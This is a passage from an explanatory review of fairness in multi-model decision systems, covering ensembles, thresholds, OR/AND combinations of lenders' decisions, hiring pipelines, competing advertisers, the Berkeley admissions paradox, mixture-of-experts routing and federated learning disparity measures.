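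They trained networks to tell shirts from T-shirts using FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. Each input was two pictures joined together. In one group the two pictures were identical, and in the other they were different pictures of the same type of clothing. When the pictures differ, a network can rely on either or both, so separately trained networks should learn to use different clues. Diversity was higher in the group with different pictures, as expected. The ensemble raised accuracy from 0.894 to 0.924 and EOD from 0.080 to 0.133. Recall and false positive rates improved for the group with different pictures and didn't change significantly for the group with identical ones.

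A second experiment used a parameter, α, to vary how strongly the groups differed.

| α | Members' accuracy | Ensemble's accuracy | Members' EOD | Ensemble's EOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.844 | 0.849 | 0.015 | 0.010 |
| 0.2 | 0.860 | 0.876 | 0.033 | 0.047 |
| 0.4 | 0.871 | 0.896 | 0.069 | 0.105 |
| 1 | 0.880 | 0.910 | 0.079 | 0.133 |

With α at 0, averaging had almost no effect on EOD. As α grew, averaging increased EOD more, by up to about 0.055. This is better evidence than the correlation because the researchers chose how much the groups differed. But it doesn't completely isolate diversity, because two different pictures of a shirt also contain more information than one picture shown twice, which makes the task easier. The members' own EOD rose with α too, so some of the increase from averaging might come from the extra information.

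### How far the studies conflict

The studies define the worse-off group differently. Ko and colleagues mostly chose classes because networks performed poorly on them, and Claucich and colleagues identified the sex with the lower accuracy. Schweighofer and colleagues call a group advantaged if it gets the positive answer more often, whether or not the networks are more accurate for it. An ensemble could therefore help the group with lower accuracy most and still favour the advantaged group.

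The choice of measure can also reverse the result. Suppose the lender tests a single network and an ensemble on 200 people from each group, 100 who would repay and 100 who would default.

| | Group A, one network | Group A, ensemble | Group B, one network | Group B, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 80% | 84% | 70% | 70% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 28% | 24% | 16% |
| Approval rate | 55% | 56% | 47% | 43% |
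| Accuracy | 75% | 78% | 73% | 77% |

Predictions for group B start out less accurate and improve more, so the accuracy gap falls from two points to one. But EOD goes from −0.10 to −0.14 and SPD from −0.08 to −0.13. This is the same pattern that Schweighofer and colleagues found for age and gender. An auditor who measured only accuracy would conclude that the ensemble was fairer, even though it is less fair by both SPD and EOD.

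The remaining difference is where the networks disagree. Ko and colleagues found that the networks disagreed more on the worst-performing classes, and those classes gained most. In the FashionMNIST tests, predictions were more diverse for the group that was already ahead, and that group gained most. Both results fit the idea that averaging helps mainly where the networks disagree. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* also suggests that combining models might improve fairness when predictions are less consistent for one group.

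Claucich and colleagues didn't report diversity by group, but wrong labels and small samples both tend to make a network's mistakes depend more on chance. That could explain why their ensembles helped the worse-performing group. If a group does worse because every network makes the same mistakes about it, averaging will do little for that group and may widen the gap by helping the other one. This explanation is plausible, but the studies used different tasks and training data, so comparing them can't confirm it. Even the two sets of CheXpert results involve different diagnoses. Claucich and colleagues found a large change in the gap between men and women when the task was to detect cloudy areas, while Schweighofer and colleagues found almost none when it was to identify normal X-rays.

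A lender could check its own networks by measuring diversity separately for repayers and defaulters in each group. Disagreement about repayers can change recall, and disagreement about defaulters can change the false positive rate. A single average for each group would hide the difference between repayers and defaulters.

### Reweighting and thresholds

Schweighofer and colleagues looked for a way to make the ensemble fairer without losing accuracy or retraining its members. They first tried giving the networks unequal weights. Among 2,000 random sets of weights, hardly any balanced accuracy and fairness better than equal weights on the two face datasets. Many sets did on CheXpert, but they couldn't find a reliable way to identify them. The weights that looked best on validation data were close to equal and didn't improve results on test data.

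They also tried giving more weight to networks with smaller gaps. The results varied widely with a setting that controlled how strongly the weights favoured those networks. Some values made the weights nearly equal, while others put so much weight on a few networks that most of the benefit of averaging disappeared. One likely difficulty is that networks trained in the same way tend to have gaps in the same direction, so the gaps can't cancel out.

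Group-specific thresholds worked better. They rely on the ensemble's scores being better calibrated than a single network's, so that a score of 0.7 is closer to a real 70% chance. A single network often gives scores near 0 or 1 even when it is wrong. When the networks in an ensemble disagree, averaging moves the score towards the middle. For a single network, moving the threshold anywhere between 0.2 and 0.8 made little difference to accuracy, and the best value changed from one training run to the next. The ensemble had a clear and stable best threshold for each group.

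For age and gender on FairFace, the researchers set thresholds on validation data with the aim of reducing SPD to 0.05.

| | Accuracy | SPD |
|---|---|---|
| Single networks | 0.794 | 0.173 |
| Single networks with group-specific thresholds | 0.789 | 0.056 |
| Ensemble | 0.816 | 0.194 |
| Ensemble with group-specific thresholds | 0.818 | 0.057 |

Schweighofer and colleagues removed most of the ensemble's gap. Accuracy rose slightly, because 0.5 wasn't the best threshold for either group. On CheXpert, the same method reduced the SPD between age groups from 0.139 to 0.057 and left accuracy almost unchanged.

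The method worked less well when the test images came from a different source. On UTKFace, thresholds chosen on FairFace images reduced the SPD between men and women only from 0.313 to 0.211, which is still far above the target. The method also sometimes made small gaps larger, because any gap up to the target counts as acceptable. When the networks predicted race on UTKFace, the SPD between men and women rose from 0.011 to 0.038. A lender whose ensemble is already within its tolerance may do better to leave the thresholds alone, and one that adjusts them needs validation data from the people who will apply.

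## Decisions joined by OR and AND, and tasks that compete for the same person

Averaging and voting are rules that a lender chooses, but OR and AND often arise because several organisations decide separately. A borrower may need approval from only one of two banks (OR), or from both a mortgage lender and an insurer (AND). Even if each company approves two groups at the same rate, the groups' final outcomes can differ.

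### Two chances of a loan

Dwork and Ilvento give an example in which everyone in group A has a 75% chance of success each time they apply. In group B, half the people always succeed and the other half have a 50% chance. The average chance with one application is therefore 75% in both groups.

Suppose everyone applies to two banks, which decide independently and give each person the same chance as before. Both banks refuse someone in group A with probability 0.25² = 0.0625, so 93.75% of the group gets at least one yes. In group B, half the people always get at least one yes and the other half do 75% of the time, for an average of 87.5%. If people need a yes from both banks instead, 0.75² = 56.25% of group A succeeds, compared with 62.5% of group B. The gap is 6.25 percentage points either way, but it favours group A under OR and group B under AND.

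| Number of banks | At least one yes, group A | At least one yes, group B | All yes, group A | All yes, group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| 2 | 93.8% | 87.5% | 56.3% | 62.5% |
| 3 | 98.4% | 93.8% | 42.2% | 56.3% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 98.4% | 23.7% | 51.6% |

The gap arises because a second application doesn't help everyone equally. For someone with chance p, it adds p(1 − p) to the chance of getting at least one yes. This is 18.75 points at p = 0.75 and 25 points at p = 0.5, but nothing for someone who always succeeds, so the average gain in group B is only 12.5 points. In general, if a group's chances have mean m and variance v, two applications give

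At least one yes: 2m − m² − v

Both yes: m² + v

The variance in individual chances is zero in group A and 0.0625 in group B, and this difference equals the gap between the groups' success rates. A wider spread of chances within a group lowers its success rate under OR and raises it under AND. With more banks, the OR gap closes because nearly everyone succeeds somewhere. The AND gap grows towards 50 points because half of group B always passes, while everyone in group A eventually fails.

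If the two banks give the same person different chances of approval, the result depends on the share of each group that both banks approve. When each bank has equal approval rates across groups, a group with more of this overlap has a lower approval rate under OR and a higher one under AND, by the same amount. An auditor who has only the banks' separate approval rates can't calculate either gap, just as separate rates don't determine the result of a majority vote.

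### Similar people and similar chances

Individual fairness requires that similar people have similar chances. To apply it, somebody first has to decide how different any two people are for the task in question, on a scale from 0 to 1. A classifier is individually fair if no two people's chances differ by more than this distance. If two borrowers are 0.1 apart and one has a 60% chance of a loan, the other's chance must be between 50% and 70%. Individual fairness is much stricter than comparing group averages because it covers every pair of people, but agreeing on the distances is difficult. Dwork and Ilvento assume the distances are known.

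They prove that individually fair classifiers can become unfair under OR even if everyone applies to all of them. This is possible for any task in which at least one pair of people has a distance strictly between 0 and 1. The proof uses two copies of the same classifier. If two people have chances p and q, the difference between their chances of at least one yes is

(p − q)(2 − p − q)

The second factor is greater than 1 whenever p and q add up to less than 1. With chances of 0.5 and 0.1, for example, a second application increases the difference from 40 to 56 percentage points. A third increases it to 60, and it doesn't fall below 40 until the ninth. Under AND the second factor is p + q, so the difference grows when p and q add up to more than 1. The two factors always add up to 2, so a difference that grows under one rule shrinks under the other.

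OR preserves fairness in some cases. Suppose a set of banks is individually fair in combination and gives everyone at least a 50% chance of at least one yes. Dwork and Ilvento prove that the combination stays fair when we add another individually fair bank that also gives everyone at least a 50% chance of a yes. The new difference between two people's chances of at least one yes is a weighted sum of their difference under the old set and their difference at the new bank. The weights are chances of refusal, so neither can exceed one half.

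They propose applying this result to stricter banks by grouping several together and treating each group as one bank. But each group must itself be fair. If seven banks each give one person a 50% chance and another a 10% chance, both people have at least a 50% chance overall, but the gap between their chances grows from 40 points at a single bank to 47 points across the group.

In the example with groups A and B, every chance is at least 0.5, so a second application preserves individual fairness. The chances of the three kinds of applicant move closer together, from 0.5, 0.75 and 1 to about 0.75, 0.94 and 1, but a gap opens between the groups. The banks could prevent the gap by giving everyone a 75% chance, but they would have to ignore what they know about the people in group B. Dwork and Ilvento think this would sacrifice accuracy to satisfy a technicality. A borrower in group B might disagree,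 because about six fewer people per hundred get a loan in group B than in group A.

Some people may also apply more times than others. If three banks each independently give a borrower a 30% chance of approval, applying to all three raises the chance of at least one approval to 66%. Students who can afford more application fees have the same advantage, even if each college judges them fairly.

AND raises a further problem when the decisions are about different things. Suppose ten students with equal academic records win places at a university. Two have private funding and eight need financial aid. The aid office has limited money, so it offers each of the ten a full package with a probability of 50%. The admissions and aid offices treat all ten alike, but the two with private funding can certainly attend, while the other eight have only a 50% chance. Whether this is unfair depends on whether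 wealth should count as a relevant difference for attending university, a question neither office has to decide.

### Gaps that multiply across stages

In a pipeline, each stage judges only the people who passed the stage before it. A person's chance of passing two stages is the chance of passing the first multiplied by the chance of passing the second after reaching it. *Fair Pipelines* (Bower, Strauss and colleagues, 2017) uses this to show that the ratios between two groups' true positive rates multiply across stages. If group B applicants who would repay a loan pass each of three stages at 90% of the rate for such applicants in group A, they get loans at 0.9³ = 73% of group A's rate. If each stage only just meets the 80% rule, that figure can fall to 0.8³ = 51%.

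In the paper's hiring example, a company has 100 applicants, interviews 20 and hires two. Ninety applicants are from a majority group and ten are from a minority group, and the same proportion of each group is qualified. The table gives expected numbers. A "threefold preference" means that qualified minority candidates pass a stage at three times the majority's rate.

| | Majority interviewed | Minority interviewed | Majority hired | Minority hired |
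|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference | 18 | 2 | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| Threefold preference for interviews | 15 | 5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Threefold preference for hiring | 18 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Threefold preference for interviews, reversed for hiring | 15 | 5 | 1.8 | 0.2 |

The expected number of hires is the same whichever stage the company applies the preference at, and a later stage can undo the preference completely.

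Multiplication also implies that a pipeline is fair if every stage passes equal shares of both groups among the people who reach it. *The Price of Local Fairness in Multistage Selection* (Emelianov, Arvanitakis and colleagues, 2019) proves this. The AND example produced a gap because its second bank doesn't meet this condition. That bank approves 75% of each group when it judges everyone, but among people the first bank approved, it approves 75% of group A and 83% of group B, because people who always succeed make up two thirds of those remaining in group B. An auditor should therefore test each stage on the people who reach it, and count only would-be repayers when testing EOD.

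Bower and colleagues point out that even this test can fail if the stages select for different qualities. Suppose a lender's first stage passes everyone with complete paperwork, regardless of group, and this includes 90% of would-be repayers in group A and 60% in group B. If the second stage approves 80% of the would-be repayers it receives from each group, the system approves 72% of them in group A and 48% in group B. To close this gap with the same second stage, the first stage would have to pass equal shares of would-be repayers from each group, even though its job is to check paperwork. That is hard to arrange when different organisations run the stages. *From Models to Systems* (2024) describes a similar problem in recommender systems, where the model that retrieves candidate items may be built with little regard for the later stages' objectives.

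A later stage can't always correct the unfairness of an earlier one, because it can't approve people who never reach it. In the paperwork example, the second stage could equalise the rates at 60% at most, by approving everyone left in group B who would repay and only two thirds of those left in group A who would.

### Should every stage be fair?

Emelianov and colleagues compare local fairness, which requires every stage to be fair, with global fairness, which applies only to the final selection. Their systems have two stages, the second of which uses more information about each candidate, and select 30% of candidates in the end. They calculated the selection with the highest precision, or positive predictive value, under each requirement, using Adult, COMPAS and German Credit data.

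Precision was up to 1.6 times as high under global fairness as under local fairness, but the globally fair system could have a gap of up to 60 percentage points at the first stage. In most cases, either the loss of precision from local fairness or the first-stage gap from global fairness was small. Local fairness usually reduced precision less when the first stage had access to the protected attribute, such as sex. Withholding that attribute until the second stage usually made the globally fair system fairer at the first stage. The calculations assume that the decision-maker knows exactly how candidates' features relate to their quality, which no real employer or lender knows.

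Some employers instead require a balanced shortlist and leave the final choice unconstrained. Parasurama and Ipeirotis (2025), in *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity*, explain that US law prohibits hiring quotas but allows policies that broaden the interview pool. They study a rule that shortlists equal numbers of men and women when most applicants are men. The screening algorithm must then use a lower cut-off for women, so the shortlisted women have lower screening scores on average. If the hiring manager uses the same criteria as the algorithm, the manager will also tend to score these women lower and hire more of the men. If the manager's scores are unrelated to the algorithm's, women make up half of the hires. If the two sets of scores are identical, the balanced shortlist has no effect on who gets hired.

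The researchers used records of nearly 800,000 applications to eight US technology firms. They trained one model to predict screening decisions and another to predict managers' decisions, then simulated balanced shortlists for jobs where women were a minority of applicants. Women made up 31% of applicants, 50% of the shortlist and 41% of those who passed the manager's first interview (36% for engineering and technical jobs). The two models' scores had an average correlation of 0.43, ranging from 0.35 in legal and public relations jobs to 0.49 in finance, excluding a small miscellaneous category.

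Parasurama and Ipeirotis recommend screening for strong candidates whom the manager would probably overlook. One way is to predict both job performance and the manager's scores, then shortlist people with high predicted performance while keeping the manager's predicted scores similar for men and women. In simulations, their approach increased the number of women hired with little loss of quality. But no firm in the study had tried it, and the model used to simulate managers was less accurate than the one for screeners.

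Adding tests doesn't necessarily make a pipeline fair either. Cohen, Lipton and Mansour (2019) show in *Efficient candidate screening under multiple tests and implications for fairness* that when tests are noisier for one group, an employer that gives both groups the same number of tests and uses the same decision rule can't get the same outcomes for both.

A stage can also treat people unfairly by how it groups them. *Individual Fairness in Pipelines* (Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan, 2020) describes a firm that chooses a project team and later promotes its best performer. The firm could give similar candidates equal chances of joining a team but always place minority candidates alongside someone more qualified, perhaps with the good intention of giving them a mentor. Each promotion would be fair within the team, but minority candidates would rarely get one. The remedy is to give similar people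 similar chances both of joining a team and of joining each kind of team.

An auditor may not have the data to test the stages. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) audited a seven-stage hiring pipeline at Barcelona's public employment agency. The agency kept no record of the make-up of the excluded pool, and employers didn't report their final decisions to it.

### One space for two advertisements

Classifiers for different tasks can also compete for the same person. Suppose a job advertiser and a household goods advertiser both want the only advertising slot on a web page. Dwork and Ilvento require fairness for each task separately, because seeing more household advertisements doesn't compensate someone for missing a job.

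Ana and Beth are equally qualified for a job, but Beth buys more household goods. A household advertiser bids on 20% of Ana's page views and 60% of Beth's, and wins whenever both advertisers bid. The job advertiser treats the two women identically, bidding on half of each woman's page views. Its ad reaches Ana with probability 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 and Beth with probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2.

Dwork and Ilvento prove that no way of settling ties rules out this problem. For any two tasks that each have some pair of people at a distance between 0 and 1, there are individually fair classifiers that become unfair when they compete. The theorem doesn't show how often this happens, so they also ran a simulation with 100 students and two simultaneous events, a seminar and a free pizza lunch. When the seminar always took priority, 23% of pairs of students had chances of a pizza invitation that differed by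 more than individual fairness allows. Settling ties with a coin toss reduced this only to 20.5%, and also caused violations in seminar invitations for 14% of pairs.

In their first repair, RandomizeThenClassify, the website picks one task at random for each page view, using the same probabilities for everyone, and runs only that task's classifier. Everyone's chance of seeing the job advertisement falls by the same factor, so the differences between people can't grow. Random selection preserves group rates for the same reason. The advertisers don't need to share information or retrain their classifiers.

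The second repair changes only the classifier that loses ties. The job advertiser finds the person who is least often available, Beth at 40%, and ignores enough of everyone else's available views to bring them down to the same rate. Ana is available 80% of the time, so the advertiser ignores half of those views.

| Chance of seeing each advertisement | Job, Ana | Job, Beth | Household, Ana | Household, Beth |
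|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household advertiser wins ties | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Coin toss settles ties | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| RandomizeThenClassify, even odds | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Adjusted job classifier | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

Both repairs reduce the number of advertisements shown. With RandomizeThenClassify, the space often stays empty because the chosen advertiser doesn't want it, even if the other one does. In the simulation, each event lost about half the value it would have had without competition. Making both classifiers more generous reduced the loss to about 40%.

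Adjusting the job classifier doesn't affect the household advertiser, but the job advertiser has to know how often its competitor claims each person. The adjustment also fails if the competitor claims all of someone's views. An auditor who tested the adjusted classifier alone would find that it favours Beth over Ana, even though the adjustment is meant to make the system treat them equally.

### Equal rates for women, but no job advertisements for mothers

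An advertiser that tracks only group averages may close a gap between groups while leaving some people out entirely. Suppose 100 men and 100 women are qualified for a job, and 40 of the women are new mothers. The household advertiser always outbids the job advertiser for new mothers, and the job advertiser reaches 60% of everyone else, which is 60 men and 36 women. To close the gap, the job advertiser bids more for women until it reaches all 60 who aren't new mothers. The job advertisement now reaches men and women at equal rates, but no new mother has seen it.

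Dwork and Ilvento warn that the job advertiser may have no way to notice this. Its data probably doesn't include parental status, which may be illegal to collect for employment purposes. The household advertiser, however, can legitimately target parents. Checking more protected groups helps only if someone thinks to check the right one. In another example, a hospital advertises cancer screening to older adults and makes sure the advertisement reaches every racial group equally. A grocery service that targets women outbids the hospital. The rates by race stay equal, but older women don't see the screening advertisement.

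An employer that wanted fewer women to apply for a technical job could exploit this competition by advertising a management role heavily to women, so that they saw that advertisement instead.

RandomizeThenClassify protects new mothers without anyone having to identify them. If the website reserves half of all views for the job advertiser, and that advertiser bids on 60% of qualified people as before, its advertisement reaches 30% each of men, new mothers and other women. However, the advertisement reaches half as many men as before, and half as many women who aren't new mothers as it did before the advertiser raised its bids.

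## When each sub-model serves a different part of the population

A bank may use a separate model at each branch, so the decision on a customer's application depends only on the model at the branch where they apply. Regional offices, hospitals and university departments divide people similarly, and some software sends each case to the sub-model that suits it best. These systems don't combine votes or scores from several sub-models. Women and men can still have different approval rates even when every sub-model treats them equally, because they may not be spread evenly across the sub-models.

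### Splitting the gap in two

Suppose a lender has two branches. One approves 30% of its applicants and the other approves 60%, and each branch approves women and men at the same rate. Most women apply to the first branch and most men to the second.

| | Approval rate | Women applying | Women approved | Men applying | Men approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branch 1 | 30% | 80 | 24 | 20 | 6 |
| Branch 2 | 60% | 20 | 12 | 80 | 48 |
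| Total | | 100 | 36 | 100 | 54 |

The lender approves 36% of women and 54% of men, so its statistical parity difference (SPD), the women's approval rate minus the men's, is −0.18. Random selection preserves equal approval rates only if each sub-model has the same weight for both groups. Here the first sub-model has a weight of 0.8 for women and 0.2 for men.

To separate the effect of the branches' decisions from the effect of where people apply, let wₖ(W) be the share of all women who apply to branch k, and rₖ(W) the share of those women whom the branch approves. Use M in the same way for men. The lender's gap is

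Σ wₖ(W)rₖ(W) − Σ wₖ(M)rₖ(M)

If every branch approved women at the rate it approves men, women's overall approval rate would be Σ wₖ(W)rₖ(M). Subtracting this quantity and adding it back gives

Gap = Σ wₖ(W)[rₖ(W) − rₖ(M)] + Σ [wₖ(W) − wₖ(M)]rₖ(M)

The first sum is the within-part term, which averages the branches' own gaps. The second is the between-part term, which comes from women and men applying to different branches. When no branch has a gap, only the second remains:

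(0.8 − 0.2) × 0.30 + (0.2 − 0.8) × 0.60 = 0.18 − 0.36 = −0.18

The same formula gives EOD if it counts only applicants who would repay. For PPV, the weights are each branch's share of the women or men the lender approved, so they change whenever a branch changes its decisions.

### How large the gap can be

To match the men's pattern of applications, 60% of the women would have to switch branches. Switching changes a woman's chance of approval by at most 30 percentage points, so the between-part term can't exceed 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. In general,

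|Between-part term| ≤ ½ Σ |wₖ(W) − wₖ(M)| × (highest rₖ(M) − lowest rₖ(M))

With two branches, the between-part term equals this limit. With more branches, it may be smaller because some of the differences cancel. If every branch also keeps its own gap within two points, the lender's total gap is at most two points more than the limit. A lender can therefore shrink the between-part term by bringing its branches' approval rates closer together, even if it can't influence where people apply.

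*Mitigating Group Bias in Federated Learning* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2023) proves a similar bound. Its second term, which doesn't involve approval rates, is the largest relative difference between the groups' shares at any branch. In the example, the share of women who apply to the first branch is four times the share of men, a relative difference of 300%. A limit above 100% rules nothing out, so the bound is useful only when the groups are spread almost identically across branches.

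They also prove that a system with no gap in any part can have a gap of almost any size overall, and that a system with gaps in its parts can have none overall. In their example, one department of a college accepts 20% of applicants and the other accepts 80%, regardless of sex. Nine out of ten women apply to the stricter department and nine out of ten men apply to the other, so the college accepts 26% of women and 74% of men.

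### Simpson's paradox at Berkeley

If the lender's branches approved 33% and 63% of women, compared with 30% and 60% of men, the within-part term would be +0.03, but the total gap would still be −0.15. Women would do better than men at each branch but worse overall, a reversal called Simpson's paradox. *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (2017) includes a proof that this can't happen when both groups have the same weights across the parts, because the between-part term is then zero.

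Recommender systems can have a similar problem, with individual users in place of branches. In *Simpson's Paradox in Recommender Fairness* (2022), the total gap in exposure between two groups of items includes a term for how differently the groups are spread across users.

The best-known case is graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in 1973. The university admitted about 44% of 8,442 male applicants and 35% of 4,321 female applicants. Textbooks often claim that these figures led to a lawsuit, but the university only feared one, according to *Simpson's Paradox and Statistical Urban Legends* (refsmmat, 2016). Each department made its own admissions decisions. The table shows the six largest departments.

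| Department | Men applying | Women applying | Share of men admitted | Share of women admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 825 | 108 | 62% | 82% |
| B | 560 | 25 | 63% | 68% |
| C | 325 | 593 | 37% | 34% |
| D | 417 | 375 | 33% | 35% |
| E | 191 | 393 | 28% | 24% |
| F | 373 | 341 | 6% | 7% |
| Total | 2,691 | 1,835 | 45% | 30% |

Four of the six departments admitted a larger share of women than of men, yet women's overall admission rate was 14 percentage points lower than men's. More than half of the men but only 7% of the women applied to departments A and B, which admitted most of their applicants.

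The split between the two terms depends on the weights. The formula above weights each department's gap by where women applied, which makes the within-part term about zero and leaves the whole 14 points between departments. Weighting by the men's applications is equally valid, but it gives a within-part term of about +7 points and a between-part term of −21, because department A, which strongly favoured women, received nearly a third of the men's applications and few of the women's. *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?* (Freedman, Pisani and Purves, 1998) weights both sexes by the applications of men and women together. The departments then admit 39% of men and 43% of women, a within-part term of +4. All three versions attribute women's lower overall rate to where they applied, but only the second and third show the departments favouring women. An auditor who reports such a split should therefore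 state the weights.

### Is a between-part gap unfair?

In 1975, Peter Bickel and two colleagues analysed the Berkeley figures and found no pattern of discrimination by the admissions committees. They blamed earlier education and socialisation for steering women towards crowded and poorly funded fields. On this view, each committee treated women and men alike and had no control over who applied. A branch manager could defend the lender's figures in the same way.

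This defence is stronger for a committee or a branch than for the institution that runs it. A university decides how many places to fund in each department, and a bank can set its branches' standards. If Berkeley had favoured the departments that men preferred, the effect would appear in the between-part term, even if every committee was fair. The applicants' choices may not have been entirely free either. A department with a reputation for treating women badly will receive fewer applications from them, and the reason won't be visible in its admission rates.

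US law has also sometimes considered a rule's effects, not just whether it treats everyone the same. In Griggs v. Duke Power (1971), the Supreme Court ruled against a company that required a high school diploma for better-paid jobs. The rule was the same for everyone, but it excluded far more black workers than white workers, and the company couldn't show that the jobs required a diploma.

Comparing admission rates within departments may not settle whether the committees were fair, either. The statistician William Kruskal objected that some unrecorded factor might influence both where people apply and whether they get in. For example, if the women who applied to an engineering department were better qualified than the men, equal admission rates could hide discrimination against the women.

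Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data*, tested whether the figures for the six departments could rule out such hidden factors as an explanation. For each department, they took the share of all male applicants who applied there and got in, or the same share for women, whichever was larger. They did the same for applicants the department refused. If these two larger shares add up to more than 1 for any department, sex must have affected admissions directly, given the paper's other assumptions. The data passed this test easily, but passing doesn't prove fairness, so they call the question "undecidable".

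The data could not have failed this test. The sum can exceed 1 only if the share of men who apply to a department and the share of women who apply there add up to more than 100%. The highest total at Berkeley was 44%, for department C, so the data would have passed even if all six departments had admitted every man and no women.

*Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness* (2022) uses the case to show only that the level of aggregation can change the conclusion, without one level being better than another. For a lender, we can go further by calculating the gap in approval rates among people who would repay. If 30% of the first branch's applicants and 60% of the second's would repay, and each branch approves exactly those people, the lender's EOD is zero despite an SPD of −0.18.

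Suppose half of the women and half of the men at each branch would repay. The first branch still approves 30% of its applicants, all of whom would repay, so it rejects 40% of those who would repay. The second approves everyone who would repay and some who would default. Each branch approves women and men who would repay at the same rate, but the lender as a whole approves 68% of the women who would repay and 92% of the men, for an EOD of −0.24. Equally reliable borrowers have different chances of approval because the branches have different standards, which is much harder to defend. Nobody can repeat this calculation for Berkeley, because the data doesn't include applicants' qualifications.

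### When software does the sorting

In a mixture of experts, a gating network sets the weight of each sub-model, or expert, for each case. Some versions run only the experts with the highest weights, so these versions work more like branches. Training adjusts the gate and the experts together to reduce a single measure of error, so nobody has to decide which people go to which expert. Applicants don't choose their expert either, so the developer can't attribute a gap to applicants' preferences.

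A gate that only adjusts weights can cause a larger gap than one that sends each person to a single expert. Suppose one expert gives every loan applicant a score of 0.3 and the other gives every applicant 0.6. If the gate gives the first expert 80% of the weight for women and 20% for men, women score 0.36 and men score 0.54. With a threshold of 0.5, the lender approves every man and no women, although each expert scores men and women the same.

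In *Fairness-Aware Mixture-of-Experts via Subgroup Reweighting and Gate Regularization*, Hwang (2026) describes what he or she calls routing-induced bias, which can arise when some subgroups are rare in the training data. A subgroup is a combination of a label and a trait, such as men labelled attractive. The common subgroups dominate training, and the gate learns to choose experts using features correlated with the trait. It then sends each subgroup mostly to a few experts and leaves others underused. Hwang observed this pattern in a four-expert model trained on the CelebA portraits.

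Hwang applied two corrections. Reweighting counts each training image in inverse proportion to the size of its subgroup. If there are 10,000 attractive women and 2,000 attractive men, each of the men's images counts five times as much. The second correction rewards the gate for spreading its weights, which it measures by their entropy:

H = −Σ gᵢ log gᵢ

Here gᵢ is the weight on expert i. With four experts, H is zero when one expert has all the weight and reaches its maximum of 1.39 when each has a quarter.

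The main task was to predict whether annotators had labelled a face attractive. Hwang measured the gap between groups with absolute average odds difference, which here averages the gap for faces with that label and the gap for faces without it. The table shows this average in percentage points, followed by accuracy.

| | Men and women | Younger and older people |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 27.8 (79.6%) | 16.8 (79.8%) |
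| Mixture of experts | 13.3 (81.0%) | 22.4 (81.1%) |
| Mixture with reweighting | 4.2 (79.6%) | Not reported |
| Mixture with both corrections | 4.1 (80.0%) | 8.3 (79.8%) |

Reweighting accounts for nearly all of the reduction in the gap between men and women. Adding the entropy reward reduced the gap by only another 0.1 points, which could easily be chance. Hwang argues that the reward also keeps the gate's weights balanced and easier to interpret. The study didn't test reweighting on one network without experts, so it doesn't show whether the experts contributed to the result.

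The evidence that routing itself causes unfairness is also mixed. Adding experts widened the gap between age groups but halved the gap between men and women. Hwang retrained the mixture but apparently took the single network's figures from earlier work, so differences in training may explain part of either change. On a second task, recognising big noses, the full method reduced the mixture's gap between men and women from 16.0 to 4.5 points, but accuracy fell from 84.1% to 80.1%.

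The entropy reward is a blunt way to prevent unequal routing, because a strong enough reward would make the gate give every expert the same weight for every face, turning the model into a plain average with no specialisation. Removing the between-part term requires only that women and men get the same weights on average. *A Model Ensemble-Based Post-Processing Framework for Fairness-Aware Prediction* describes FairMOE, a method that instead limits how much sensitive attributes can influence the choice of expert.

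### Unique, redundant and masked disparity

An organisation that sees only its own customers can measure the fairness gap among them but not the gap across the whole system. *Demystifying Local & Global Fairness Trade-offs in Federated Learning* (Hamman and Dutta, 2023) studies how the two gaps are related. In its main example, the clients are banks that build a loan model together while each keeps its own records. The results also apply if each client adapts the model to its own customers.

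They measure disparity by how much information a decision gives about a person's group, in bits. Zero bits means the groups have equal approval rates. With equal numbers of women and men, one bit means the decision always reveals the applicant's sex. The scale isn't proportional to SPD. The lender with two branches has a gap of 18 percentage points, which is only 0.024 bits.

Global disparity is this quantity calculated over everyone. Local disparity is the average of each client's value, weighted by the number of people at that client. Hamman and Dutta use three extreme examples to show how the two can differ.

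| | First client | Second client | Global disparity | Local disparity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unique disparity | Approves all men and no women | Approves all men and no women | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Redundant disparity | 90% women, refuses everyone | 90% men, approves everyone | 0.53 bits | 0 bits |
| Masked disparity | Approves all men and no women | Approves all women and no men | 0 bits | 1 bit |

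In the first and third examples, both clients have the same mix of women and men. In the second, each client treats its own customers alike, but the system approves 10% of women and 90% of men if the clients are the same size. In the third, the clients' opposite gaps cancel out. Real systems usually have some of each kind:

Global disparity = unique + redundant

Local disparity = unique + masked

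Unique disparity is the lowest local disparity possible given each group's overall approval rate and how the group is distributed across clients. Subtracting it from global disparity gives redundant disparity, and subtracting it from local disparity gives masked disparity. The lender's two branches have no local disparity, so all 0.024 bits of its global disparity are redundant.

These names can be misleading. Suppose both branches instead approved 36% of women and 54% of men. The overall rates and the distribution of applicants would be the same as before. Unique disparity is again zero, because the original branches produced those same figures with no local disparity. The global 0.024 bits counts as redundant and the local 0.015 bits as masked, even though nothing is cancelling out. The within-part and between-part formula correctly attributes the whole gap to decisions inside the branches.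 Redundant disparity therefore measures how much of a gap the sorting of applicants could explain, which may be more than it actually does.

### When one kind of fairness implies the other

Hamman and Dutta prove that when local disparity falls to zero, global disparity does too only if redundant disparity is zero. Redundant disparity is zero if women and men are spread across the clients in the same proportions, which also makes the between-part term zero. It is also zero if there is no masked disparity and each client approves the same share of its applicants. A system with no global disparity is still unfair locally if it has any masked disparity.

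A further theorem states that local disparity never exceeds global disparity "if and only if" masked disparity is zero. Only the "if" part is correct. The two equations imply that local disparity is no higher than global disparity whenever masked disparity is no higher than redundant disparity, even if masked disparity isn't zero. Several of the paper's own experiments are examples of this.

To test the theory, Hamman and Dutta divided the Adult income data between two clients in three ways. They then repeated the training with a penalty for any gap in each client's own data. The table gives disparities in bits.

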